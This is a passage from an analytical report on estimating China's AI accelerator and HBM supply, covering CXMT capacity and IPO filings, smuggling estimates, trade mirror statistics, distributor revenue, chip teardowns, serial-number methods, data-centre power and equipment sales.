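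XMC may not be making HBM yet. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has been building a line for 3,000 HBM wafers a month since early 2024, with no confirmed production. Excluding XMC lowers Huawei's total by about 12%.

Patel and colleagues, whose research firm also produced the wafer figures, had forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. A 910C takes eight stacks, so 2 million would make at most 250,000 of them. The same stacks would be enough for half a million 950DTs, so a forecast in chips is hard to use without knowing which chip it refers to.

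### Has the increase begun?

Other reports cast doubt on whether CXMT will reach 30,000. In April 2026 ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT was still ordering only enough HBM3 materials and parts to make samples. An industry source told the outlet that mass production before the end of the year looked unlikely. Korean suppliers compete with CXMT and may have an interest in saying this, but the claim about orders is fairly concrete, which makes it less likely to be wrong.

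If CXMT stayed at 5,000 wafers a month until the end of April and then climbed steadily to 30,000 by December, it would still meet the year-end forecast, but the number of wafers used for 2026's chips would fall by a third, from 111,000 to about 74,000. And if the early wafers were only for samples, few of them would have ended up in sellable chips.

Later reports are more encouraging for CXMT but inconclusive. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes an early production run, before the process is fully qualified, with mass production possible in 2027. Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months.

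CXMT is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, with a reported capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, this closely matches the forecast of 30,000. If it is a stack, the plant could supply only 90,000 four-stack chips a year. The plant's cost suggests that the units are wafers, because it is worth at least $2.5 billion, while 360,000 24-gigabyte stacks a year would bring in only about $130 million at $15 a gigabyte.

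CXMT has a strong commercial reason to move slowly into HBM. Ordinary memory gives it higher margins and far more bits per wafer. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) attributes part of its growth to foreign rivals moving capacity into server memory and HBM, which left it more of the ordinary market. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push it towards HBM anyway, so their later figures, including a forecast of 100,000 wafers a month in 2028, depend partly on a guess about policy.

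### What CXMT's listing documents reveal

CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai in July 2026, so outsiders can now compare its accounts with the analysts' numbers. In its listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), the company and its directors vouch that the document contains no false statements or major omissions, and accept legal liability for it.

The documents do not give HBM output or yield. In *上市保荐书* (2025), the letter recommending the listing, CXMT's sponsor describes the company's products as DDR and LPDDR, the ordinary memory used in computers and phones. CXMT's auditor, in *审计报告* (2026), names the same two families as the company's main products and reports 60.2 billion yuan in revenue from its main DRAM products in 2025. Wang and colleagues calculate that DDR and LPDDR made up about 99% of CXMT's revenue that year.

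One per cent of CXMT's $8.6 billion revenue, or $86 million, gives a rough ceiling on its HBM sales. At $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses for smuggled HBM, this would pay for about 240,000 24-gigabyte stacks, enough for 60,000 four-stack chips. The true number was probably lower, because the 1% must also cover everything else CXMT sells. However, CXMT also sells memory as whole wafers. If another company stacked the memory, CXMT's accounts would include only the price of the wafers, so the same revenue could represent more HBM.

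The accounts are good evidence against earlier press reports of large volumes. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed one such report in August 2024. If CXMT was mass-producing HBM2 then, it had earned very little revenue from it by the end of 2025.

This ceiling will rise as ordinary memory gets more expensive. CXMT earned $22.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and 1% of that would cover more than 600,000 stacks. A company with fast-growing DRAM sales could start making a useful amount of HBM without noticeably changing the percentages.

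The prospectus is weaker evidence about CXMT's plans. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026), the prospectus assigns 29.5 billion yuan to wafer lines, DRAM upgrades and research, with no HBM project. This contradicts the headline of DIGITIMES's *CXMT seeks US$4.1bn in China's biggest 2026 IPO for DDR5, HBM*. But CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan and described the rest only as working capital. The Shanghai packaging plant shows that the company is spending on HBM, and it has good reason not to advertise this because US officials could tighten controls on its equipment.

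### When a chip can do without HBM

HBM supply limits production only of chips that need HBM. In 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for training leading models or running them at scale. That view also suited their case for tighter controls on HBM, since such controls matter more if nothing can replace it.

Huawei seems to have found a use for the slower memory in the Ascend 950PR, which it designed for the stage of running a language model that reads the user's text. That stage takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer requires repeatedly fetching the model from memory. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses memory similar to LPDDR, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

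Huawei calls the memory its own HBM and doesn't say who makes it. Comparing the memory Huawei would need with the likely supply favours Epoch AI's reading. Huawei's reported target is 750,000 950PRs. If each has 112 gigabytes, the figure Tom's Hardware gives for the first card to use one, they would need 84 million gigabytes in total. CXMT is estimated above to make only 31 to 41 million gigabytes of HBM in 2026. Unless Huawei has another large supplier, either most of the memory is not conventional HBM or Huawei can't meet the target.

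If the 84 million gigabytes were ordinary memory, CXMT could easily supply them. If a wafer of ordinary memory yields at least three times the 370 gigabytes calculated for an HBM wafer, CXMT would need at most about 76,000 wafers, or 2% of what it can process in a year. Processor dies or packaging, rather than memory, would then limit the number of 950PRs. Counting only HBM stacks would miss about half of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

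HBM still limits how many fast chips Huawei can make. Among the 750,000 950PRs and the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM, the 950PRs are 76% of the chips but provide only 56% of the memory bandwidth.

Designers can also make more chips from a limited supply of HBM by putting less of it on each one. The 950DT comes with 96 or 144 gigabytes, so the same supply is enough for 50% more chips if they are all the smaller version. Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 gigabytes for its Rubin Ultra, down from about a terabyte in early reports. An upper bound on HBM is therefore safest in gigabytes, and converting it to an upper bound on chips requires dividing by the smallest amount of memory per chip that the designer might accept.

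## Using trade records and distributor accounts to trace unreported flows

CXMT's output caps the number of fast chips Huawei can make only if Huawei gets no memory from other sources. Foreign HBM and finished Nvidia chips can both enter China in violation of US export controls. The Nvidia chips add to computing capacity there without appearing in anyone's reported sales to China. Estimators have looked for both in customs records, court cases, press investigations, and distributors' monthly revenue.

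### Comparing both sides of a border

A shipment from South Korea to China should appear in Korea's export statistics and again in China's import statistics. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics and look at the gap between them:

gap = imports recorded by the buyer's country − exports recorded by the seller's country

Suppose Korea records $800 million of memory exports to a country that records $1 billion of memory imports from Korea. Part of the $200 million gap may have ordinary causes. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporting countries leave them out, although this adds little for goods as light and valuable as chips. Cargo that leaves in December may arrive in January and be counted in the next year's imports. The rest could be memory that Korean exporters thought was going somewhere else. A gap that opens just after a new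 export control is more suspicious than one that has existed for ten years.

Even a large sale leaves no gap between two countries' trade records if both declare it. For example, the Samsung HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before US controls took effect should have raised South Korea's recorded exports and China's recorded imports by the same amount.

The bigger difficulty is telling what was in the shipment. Most countries use the same six-digit customs codes, which are too broad to isolate AI hardware:

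| Code | What it covers | What it mixes together |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.32 | Memory chips | HBM, ordinary DRAM and flash storage |
| 8542.31 | Processors, with or without memory in the package | AI accelerators, phone processors and simple controllers |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts | Accelerator boards and much cheaper components |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers and ordinary ones |

Some countries add digits to the international trade codes. South Korea's longer codes separate DRAM from flash and include a line for multichip memory, which analysts often use to follow HBM exports. That line also includes memory packages for phones, and analysts can no longer distinguish HBM by its price.

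Packaging also makes memory harder to trace through trade records. Korean HBM enters Taiwan as memory but leaves under the customs code for processors or inside a server. Nvidia's H20s legally carried HBM into China this way, and a comparison of Korean and Chinese memory statistics would have missed it.

Re-exports through Hong Kong cause large gaps between exporters' and importers' records, even without smuggling. If a Korean firm sells memory to a Hong Kong trader, Korea may record an export to Hong Kong. When the trader sends the memory to mainland China, the mainland records an import from Korea, because it classifies imports by country of origin. An estimator can treat Hong Kong and the mainland as one market, but then has to subtract Hong Kong's re-exports to other places, which are reported under the same broad codes.

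Trade data are best at revealing unreported flows where there was little trade before. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a Nikkei Asia analysis of customs data, which found that shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022. It also cites a Senate report that chip imports into Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. Those countries had no chip industry that could explain the increase.

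Singapore's figures are much harder to interpret. Grunewald and Fist note that it accounted for 18% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue and infer that a reasonable share of those chips was going to China. But Nvidia records revenue by billing location, and has said that less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped to Singapore. Many international companies pay their bills there, so the 18% is weak evidence of diversion.

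Quantities are also safer than values for estimating production. According to SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026), the value of world memory exports reached a record in April 2026, while the volume was largely unchanged from a year earlier.

### Estimating how many chips reached China

Prosecutors and journalists have supplied better evidence on finished accelerators than customs services have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses their evidence to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity, and the top of the interval would be more than half. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow.

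Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimates the total from each end. On the supply side, it starts with public allegations:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two unproven cases make up nine tenths of the computing capacity. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI converts this to 80,000 chips by assuming that half were B200s. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China but alleges that most of the rest also went there, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. When the Department of Justice announced charges against three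 people for diverting AI technology, it wrote that "every fact described should be treated as an allegation". Supermicro said in response to earlier reports that it follows all US export rules.

The figure for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is the difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, but they could also be in storage or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

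The documented total of 282,000 is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval, but Epoch AI calls it "neither a ceiling nor a floor" because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI still considers a true total above 300,000 almost certain. That claim is stronger than its own interval supports, since the interval leaves a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

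### Allowing for what nobody detected

To get from detected cases to all smuggling, Epoch AI in effect calculates:

total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

A simplified version shows which assumption matters most. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that the reporting is about 80% accurate, which reduces this to 153,000. The total then depends on the detection rate:

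| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of the supply side gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate accounts for most of the interval's width. Epoch AI gives the range for that rate inconsistently, as 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a note. The range for the accuracy of reporting, 61 to 94%, changes the total by a factor of only 1.5.

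The number of undetected cases cannot be calculated from the detected ones alone. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the detection rate, about 25%, is based partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

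The method is also very sensitive to individual cases. Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, the same calculation at a 25% detection rate would give about 96,000, less than a sixth of the total with them included. Before those cases became public, an estimator should have assumed a lower detection rate but could not have known how much lower.

PBS reported in 2026 that Taiwan had charged nine people, including Nvidia and Supermicro staff, over exports of servers with B300 chips. Supermicro described two of those arrested as former employees. If the servers shipped in 2025, the case belongs in the documented total for that year. The estimate of all smuggling need not rise by the same amount if it was already based on the assumption that most smuggling is hidden and some will later be discovered.

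### Counting the sellers in China

The buyer-side estimate follows Grunewald and Fist, who wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. By June 2025 their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000.

Most of the later figure comes from multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Press reports and their own searches suggested about 70 sellers, and they used a range of 38 to 150. For sales per seller, they used 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric means of the two ranges give:

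75 sellers × 1,565 chips = about 118,000 chips a year

Their median is a little higher, partly because they also allow for larger sales through cloud companies.

Sales per seller is by far the weaker input. The top of its range is 59 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of sellers. Grunewald and Fist calculated from press reports that the average seller handled about 200 chips a year, and they used that as the bottom of their range. If it were the true average, 75 sellers would have sold 15,000 chips. They assumed a higher average because journalists had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. A few sellers that large could easily sell more chips than all the small ones combined, but it is hard to know how many large sellers there are.

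Grunewald and Fist also found 57 online listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. On one site, the listings that gave stock averaged 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 98,000 GPUs. This total is the stock at one moment, while the estimate of 140,000 covers a year's sales, so it supports the estimate less than it seems to. Some listings may also be fake, and several sellers may advertise the same servers. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Their paper also argues for a larger enforcement budget, which a high estimate supports.

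Epoch AI applies the same method to both years, with a few changes. It raises the limit on sales per seller for the months when the United States restricted the H20, because the Financial Times reported that one reseller sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scales up its estimate to include the rest. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

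### How far the estimates agree

Epoch AI's final figure is a weighted average of random draws from its two models. The bottom of the combined interval, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either model's interval because a low draw from one model is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. This narrower range is justified if the two models' errors are unrelated, but five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both models rely on some of the same newspaper investigations. Treating either model as possibly right, and drawing from one or the other instead of averaging, would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

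The main public estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets, are:

| | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, because Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and half of Epoch AI's method also comes from CNAS. Over the two years, Epoch AI counts 23% more chips than ChinaTalk and 47% more computing capacity. The gap in capacity is larger because Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with more than twice the computing capacity of an H100.

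### Reading a distributor's monthly revenue

There are fewer cases of smuggled HBM to count, but companies listed in Taiwan publish monthly revenue. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis alleged that two of them, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday Technology, were supplying HBM that ended up in China despite the US controls. CoAsia distributes Samsung's HBM, and Faraday designs chips for other companies. SemiAnalysis cited a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue just after the controls took effect. The allegation is unproven, and SemiAnalysis described the shipments as "technically allowed".

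Epoch AI turns the revenue into an amount of memory:

diverted HBM in gigabytes = (revenue − baseline revenue) ÷ $15

Suppose a distributor normally earns $60 million a month and then earns $150 million a month for three months. The excess is $270 million, or 18 million gigabytes at $15 a gigabyte. If its lawful business had grown to $90 million a month, the excess would be only $180 million and the estimate would fall by a third. Buyers may well pay extra for memory that is hard to get, and at $30 a gigabyte the original estimate would halve.

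Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the diverted HBM goes to Huawei. In its scenario, Huawei gets enough for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. With an 80% packaging yield, this requires excess revenue of about $450 million in 2025 and $180 million in 2026. The 2025 figure is only 1.3% of that year's world HBM revenue, so comparing world HBM supply with use could not confirm it or rule it out. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario.

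Adding CoAsia's and Faraday's excess revenue could count the same memory twice. SemiAnalysis alleged that CoAsia sold HBM to Faraday, which shipped it on, so both companies' revenue would include the value of that HBM.

A revenue jump can also have innocent causes, and other records can help to identify them:

| Innocent cause | What an estimator would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Memory prices rise | Other memory distributors' revenue rises too |
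| Customers order early to avoid a tariff or shortage | Revenue later falls below its old level |
| The company wins a large lawful contract | Its accounts or customers mention the project |
| It starts booking the full price of goods instead of a commission | Revenue jumps but gross profit barely changes |
| It buys another company | The increase starts on the date of the purchase |

Faraday's growth may have a lawful explanation. In April 2025 an analyst writing on Smartkarma, an investment research site, attributed the growth to packaging services for AI chips and expected it to continue. If Faraday bought the HBM for a lawful customer's chips and included it in the bill, its revenue would rise by the full value of the HBM.

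In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the companies' revenue had returned to normal. They believed the flow had stopped because they had exposed it, but that HBM could still be arriving from other sources. The fall in revenue fits their allegation, but revenue would also fall after a large lawful project ended.

Price changes make the method particularly unreliable for 2026. If a distributor's prices rose by 57% in a quarter, as CXMT's apparently did, its monthly revenue would go from $60 million to $94 million even if it sold no more memory. The formula would convert that increase into an estimate of about 2.3 million gigabytes of diverted HBM a month. Basing the baseline on similar distributors' revenue would remove much of this error.

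## Evidence the producer does not report: teardowns, serial numbers, satellite images and machine sales

Taking a chip apart shows fairly plainly who made its silicon and memory, whereas a jump in a distributor's revenue can have many explanations. Serial numbers, satellite images of buildings and sales of factory machines can also reveal things the producer hasn't published. None of these sources measures output directly, so an estimator has to know what each one does measure and how easily the producer could distort it.

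### Taking a chip apart

TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that dismantles chips and sells its findings, announced in August that it had completed its initial analyses of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that the firm had examined several samples and concluded that TSMC made the processor dies. *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, a forum post that reproduces more of the Bloomberg article, adds that the memory was HBM2E, an older generation. The firm found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix in two different samples.

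This is strong evidence of origin, because Huawei could print any name on a package but could not easily give SMIC's silicon the fine structure of TSMC's. It could more easily mislead analysts by controlling which chips reach the open market. The finding also means that if Kessler's figure of 200,000 covered only all-Chinese chips, it left out at least some of Huawei's 910Cs.

A few samples are much weaker evidence of how common the foreign parts were. Suppose TechInsights had picked three 910Cs at random and found TSMC dies in all of them. If only 37% of all 910Cs had TSMC dies, this would happen about one time in twenty (0.37³), so 37% is the lower limit at 95% confidence. Ten such chips would raise the limit to 74%, and thirty would raise it to 90%. Finding Samsung memory in one chip and SK Hynix memory in another proves that Huawei used both suppliers, but one could easily have supplied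 most of the memory. If 90% of the chips had Samsung memory and 10% had SK Hynix's, two random chips would differ 18% of the time.

The samples were probably not random either. Chips that a research firm can buy may come from one batch or a few months of production, and chips bought by mid-2025 do not show what Huawei used later, as its foreign stock ran down.

Teardowns can't reveal production volume, because the parts would look the same whether Huawei had made 200,000 chips or 2 million. TrendForce relays a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank, whose sources said that TSMC had made over 2 million dies for Huawei, enough for a million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.9 million dies is 45% higher, and the teardown is consistent with both. The CSIS sources also said that about 75% of the 910Cs had completed advanced packaging. That figure could be a yield, which would reduce the million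 to 750,000, or a measure of progress, in which case the remaining quarter may still have been awaiting packaging.

A teardown can still improve a volume estimate by revealing the die size. Epoch AI puts each of the 910C's two dies at about 665 mm² and each of the Ascend 950's at about 400 mm². By the dies-per-wafer formula, a wafer fits about 77 of the larger dies or 137 of the smaller ones. Using the wrong die size would throw the estimate off by a factor of about 1.8, before accounting for yield.

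### Counting from serial numbers

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began to estimate German production from the markings on captured equipment. Its best-known estimates were for tanks, and statisticians now call this kind of estimation the German tank problem.

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total, and an army captures *k* of them at random. The highest captured number is *m*. Below it lie *m* − *k* numbers that the army has not seen, spread over *k* gaps, so the average gap is (*m* − *k*) ÷ *k*, or *m*/*k* − 1. On average, the gap between *m* and the true total should be just as long. The estimate is therefore:

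total ≈ m + m/k − 1

If the army captures five tanks numbered 23, 58, 91, 132 and 160, the estimate is 160 + 32 − 1, or 191. The chance that all five come from the lowest fraction *p* of the series is about *p*⁵, which gives a 90% interval of 162 to 291. With twenty captured tanks and a highest number of 182, the estimate would be almost the same, but the interval would be only 183 to 211.

Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe how far the results departed from what the Allies believed. The accepted estimate of all the tanks that Germany had made was about 40,000, while the serial numbers implied no more than 14,000. For 1942 alone the two figures were 18,000 and 3,400. German records later made it possible to check individual months:

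| Month | Tanks made, by German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from ordinary intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was 39% too high, and the other two were within 10% of actual production. The intelligence estimates were four and a half to eight times actual production. According to Ruggles and Brodie, secret sources and interrogations produced so many contradictory reports that analysts could find support for any output rate, so they chose whichever seemed reasonable.

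The simple formula would not have been enough for tank chassis, because their numbers had gaps. German officials gave each manufacturer its own bands of numbers, and when a design changed, the manufacturer skipped to the next block of 100. In the analysts' sample, 37% of the Mark I numbers came from the lowest quarter of a block and 18% from the highest. If the factories had used every number in the lowest quarters, they had used about 68% of all the numbers, and ignoring the gaps would have inflated the count by almost half. Gearbox numbers ran in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank, so they gave good estimates from far fewer examples.

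The most impressive result came from the wheels of two Panther tanks. Each tyre carried the number of the mould that had shaped it. On the newer tank, about 20 tyres came from one company, and their highest mould number was 77. The formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds, and the analysts reached the same figure. They asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could make, allowed for replacements and estimated that 270 Panthers were made in February 1944, close to the true figure of 276. The close match was partly luck, because the method assumed that the tyre factories were working at capacity.

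Germany kept its serial numbers orderly because it needed them to trace faults and order spare parts, even though from 1940 it replaced manufacturers' names with codes for security. The numbers were not meant to impress the Allies, unlike the propaganda that Ruggles and Brodie blame for the high estimates.

Serial numbers misled the analysts about production of the V-1 flying bomb. They could not decipher the numbers on finished bombs, so they used the numbers on components, which suggested that production was rising sharply. Launches did not rise to match. After the war the analysts learned that their component count was right, but a shortage of sheet metal had held back assembly. Similarly, an estimate of Ascend output based only on processor dies would be too high whenever memory supply limits production.

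### Would it work for chips?

Manufacturers burn an identifier into each die while it is still on the wafer, and an inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. But Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that the standard identifier typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, rather than a running count. The highest position in a sample would show only how many dies fit on a wafer, which an estimator can already work out from the die's area.

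The lot number could be more useful if the manufacturer numbers its lots in order and keeps a separate series for each product. Suppose the highest lot number on ten Ascend dies, each from a different chip, is 1,000. The formula then gives 1,099 lots. At 25 wafers per lot and 77 dies per wafer, that is about 2.1 million dies, including defective ones. At two dies each, that would be enough for about 530,000 910Cs if half the dies worked, but only 320,000 if 30% did. Even under these favourable assumptions, the method gives an estimate of wafers but not of yield. If SMIC numbers every customer's lots in a single series, the estimate would also include wafers made for other customers.

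Even lot codes in no recognisable order would give some indication of the number of lots, because two chips are more likely to share a lot when there are fewer lots. A hundred chips make 4,950 pairs, so five matching pairs would suggest about 990 lots, assuming lots of equal size. But chips that one buyer received together would match more often than chips chosen at random, which would make output look smaller than it was.

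A chip's identifier is very hard to change after production because it consists of tiny fuses that the manufacturer can blow but not restore. Rewriting them means exposing the die and working on it with an ion beam. Choosing an uninformative code beforehand takes almost no effort, since the manufacturer can look up each chip in a database. A chipmaker that expected outsiders to collect its numbers could therefore defeat the method far more easily than Germany could have.

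### Buildings and electricity

A satellite image can't show what is inside a data centre, but the building's size, cooling equipment and electricity supply limit how many chips it can run. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, link power to chips with this formula:

peak power = number of chips × rated power per chip × 2.03 × PUE

The 2.03 accounts for the other hardware in the system, such as ordinary processors, storage and network switches. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power use divided by that of its computers. The authors put it at about 1.10 for AI data centres in 2025.

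An estimator who knows a site's power can use the formula to work out how many chips it could hold. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts and needs about 1.56 kilowatts of site capacity, so a 300-megawatt site could hold 192,000 of them. Pilz and colleagues list xAI's Colossus, the largest system they knew of in March 2025, at about 300 megawatts and 200,000 chips. The power and chip figures may not be independent, because they calculated the power of 85% of their systems from the chips. For systems whose owners reported their power, the calculated and reported figures correlated at 0.97. That is encouraging, but when systems vary widely in size, the correlation can be high even if individual estimates are well off.

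Estimating the count also requires knowing the type of chip. If the 300-megawatt site held B200s, which are rated at 1,000 watts, it would have room for only 134,000, but these would equal about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues could not find a rated power for some Chinese chips.

Electricity records also differ in what they measure. A permit or grid connection sets a maximum, which may cover buildings the developer has not yet built. Electricity bills show average use. Peak use was about 1.5 times the average on the supercomputers with data for both. An estimator who mistook an average of 300 megawatts for the peak would calculate 192,000 H100s, when the true number could be 288,000.

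Faking a large data centre would be expensive. An empty 300-megawatt site would cost $3.5 billion at the $11.7 million per megawatt that Pilz and colleagues take from a 2025 estimate. Hiding chips is much easier, because an owner can spread them across many ordinary buildings. The smallest system that qualified for Pilz and colleagues' dataset in March 2025 had about 2,000 H100-equivalents, so a company that divided 100,000 H100s equally among sixty sites would not have appeared in it.

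That dataset shows how much public records can miss. Pilz and colleagues searched mainly company announcements, a public ranking of supercomputers and reports about AI models, and found about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They estimate that these made up only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage was very uneven:

| Owner or chip | Publicly reported total | In the dataset |
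|---|---|---|
| Meta's H100s | 350,000 | 149,000 |
| Google's H100s (2024 purchases) | 170,000 | 8,000 |
| ByteDance's H100-generation chips | 310,000 | 8,000 |
| All H100s and H200s | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 |
| All Google TPUs | More than 4 million | 95,000 |

Nvidia and AMD want to advertise successful installations to other buyers, while Google gains little by announcing where it puts its own TPUs. Some Chinese owners have another reason to stay quiet, since publicity could attract US regulators' attention.

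Multiplying the dataset by five or ten to estimate the world total would give results that differ by a factor of two. The method would also be circular, because the authors calculated the dataset's coverage partly from public estimates of chip production. Epoch AI once used data centres to estimate Amazon's chips. Satellite searches could find large sites that no company has announced, but they would miss small sites and chips in ordinary-looking buildings.

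Images of factories leave an even wider range of possible production estimates. A photograph of CXMT's packaging plant in Shanghai could show whether construction is on schedule, but not how many machines are inside, how many of the stacks work, or whether the plant's "units" are wafers or stacks.

### What machine sales can bound

A finished factory makes nothing until someone installs its machines, and many of the companies that build them publish their sales by region. For lithography machines, the limit on output is:

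wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × working hours per month ÷ printing passes per wafer

In an invented example, ten machines that each process 200 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month can make 1.2 million passes a month. The factory can finish 30,000 wafers a month if each needs 40 passes, but only 20,000 if each needs 60. The number of passes matters for SMIC because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and has to print fine patterns in several passes with older ones. Epoch AI notes that pushing this technique further would lower SMIC's throughput.

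The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) reports that China provided 33% of ASML's sales in 2025 and 36% in the last quarter, and that ASML expected about 20% for 2026. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* gives total sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, so China's part was about €10.8 billion. ASML was almost certainly expecting the value of its sales to China to fall, as well as their share of the total. Dassen expected EUV revenue to rise significantly in 2026, which would lower China's share even if China bought as much as before, but total sales would have to reach €54 billion for €10.8 billion to be only 20% of them.

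Most of that money cannot be tied to AI specifically. Chinese factories use the same kinds of lithography machine to make chips for phones, cars and household goods, and ASML's regional totals do not show which plants bought the machines. The sales put an upper limit on China's total chip production, but that limit is far too high to constrain Ascend production.

Besi, another Dutch company, is closer to the subject because it makes machines that assemble chips into packages. The regional figures in Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), which are unaudited, show a sharp rise in China during 2025:

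| Period | Revenue from China | China's share of revenue | Orders from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | €40.5 million | 28% | €39.7 million |
| Q2 2025 | €37.5 million | 25% | €44.4 million |
| Q3 2025 | €54.5 million | 41% | €65.6 million |
| Q4 2025 | €74.7 million | 45% | €112.1 million |
| All of 2025 | €207.2 million | 35% | €261.8 million |
| All of 2024 | €204.3 million | 34% | €180.2 million |

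Epoch AI cites the rise in China's share of revenue, from about 27% in the first half of the year to 45% in the last quarter, as a "noisy" sign of Chinese investment in advanced packaging. The rise is less striking given that China's share was already 40% in the first quarter of 2024, and the share barely changed over the full year. Part of the third-quarter increase came from weaker sales elsewhere. If revenue outside China had stayed at its second-quarter level, China's third-quarter share would have been 33% instead of 41%.

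Orders are better evidence here. Besi's orders from China rose by 45% in 2025, and in the fourth quarter they were almost three times as high as a year earlier. Its chief executive, Richard Blickman, told investors that demand from Chinese packaging firms was rising as the country builds AI infrastructure. He had reason to sound optimistic, but the orders support his claim. Besi's *Press Releases* (2026) put worldwide orders for the first quarter of 2026 at €269.7 million, about twice as high as a year earlier.

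Estimating chip output from those orders would require knowing which machines the customers bought, how many a packaging line needs and how much of the line's output goes into accelerators. Besi publishes none of this by country. Some of the machines are hybrid bonders, which join pieces of silicon directly without solder. Huawei does not plan to use its own version of that technique in an Ascend chip until 2030.

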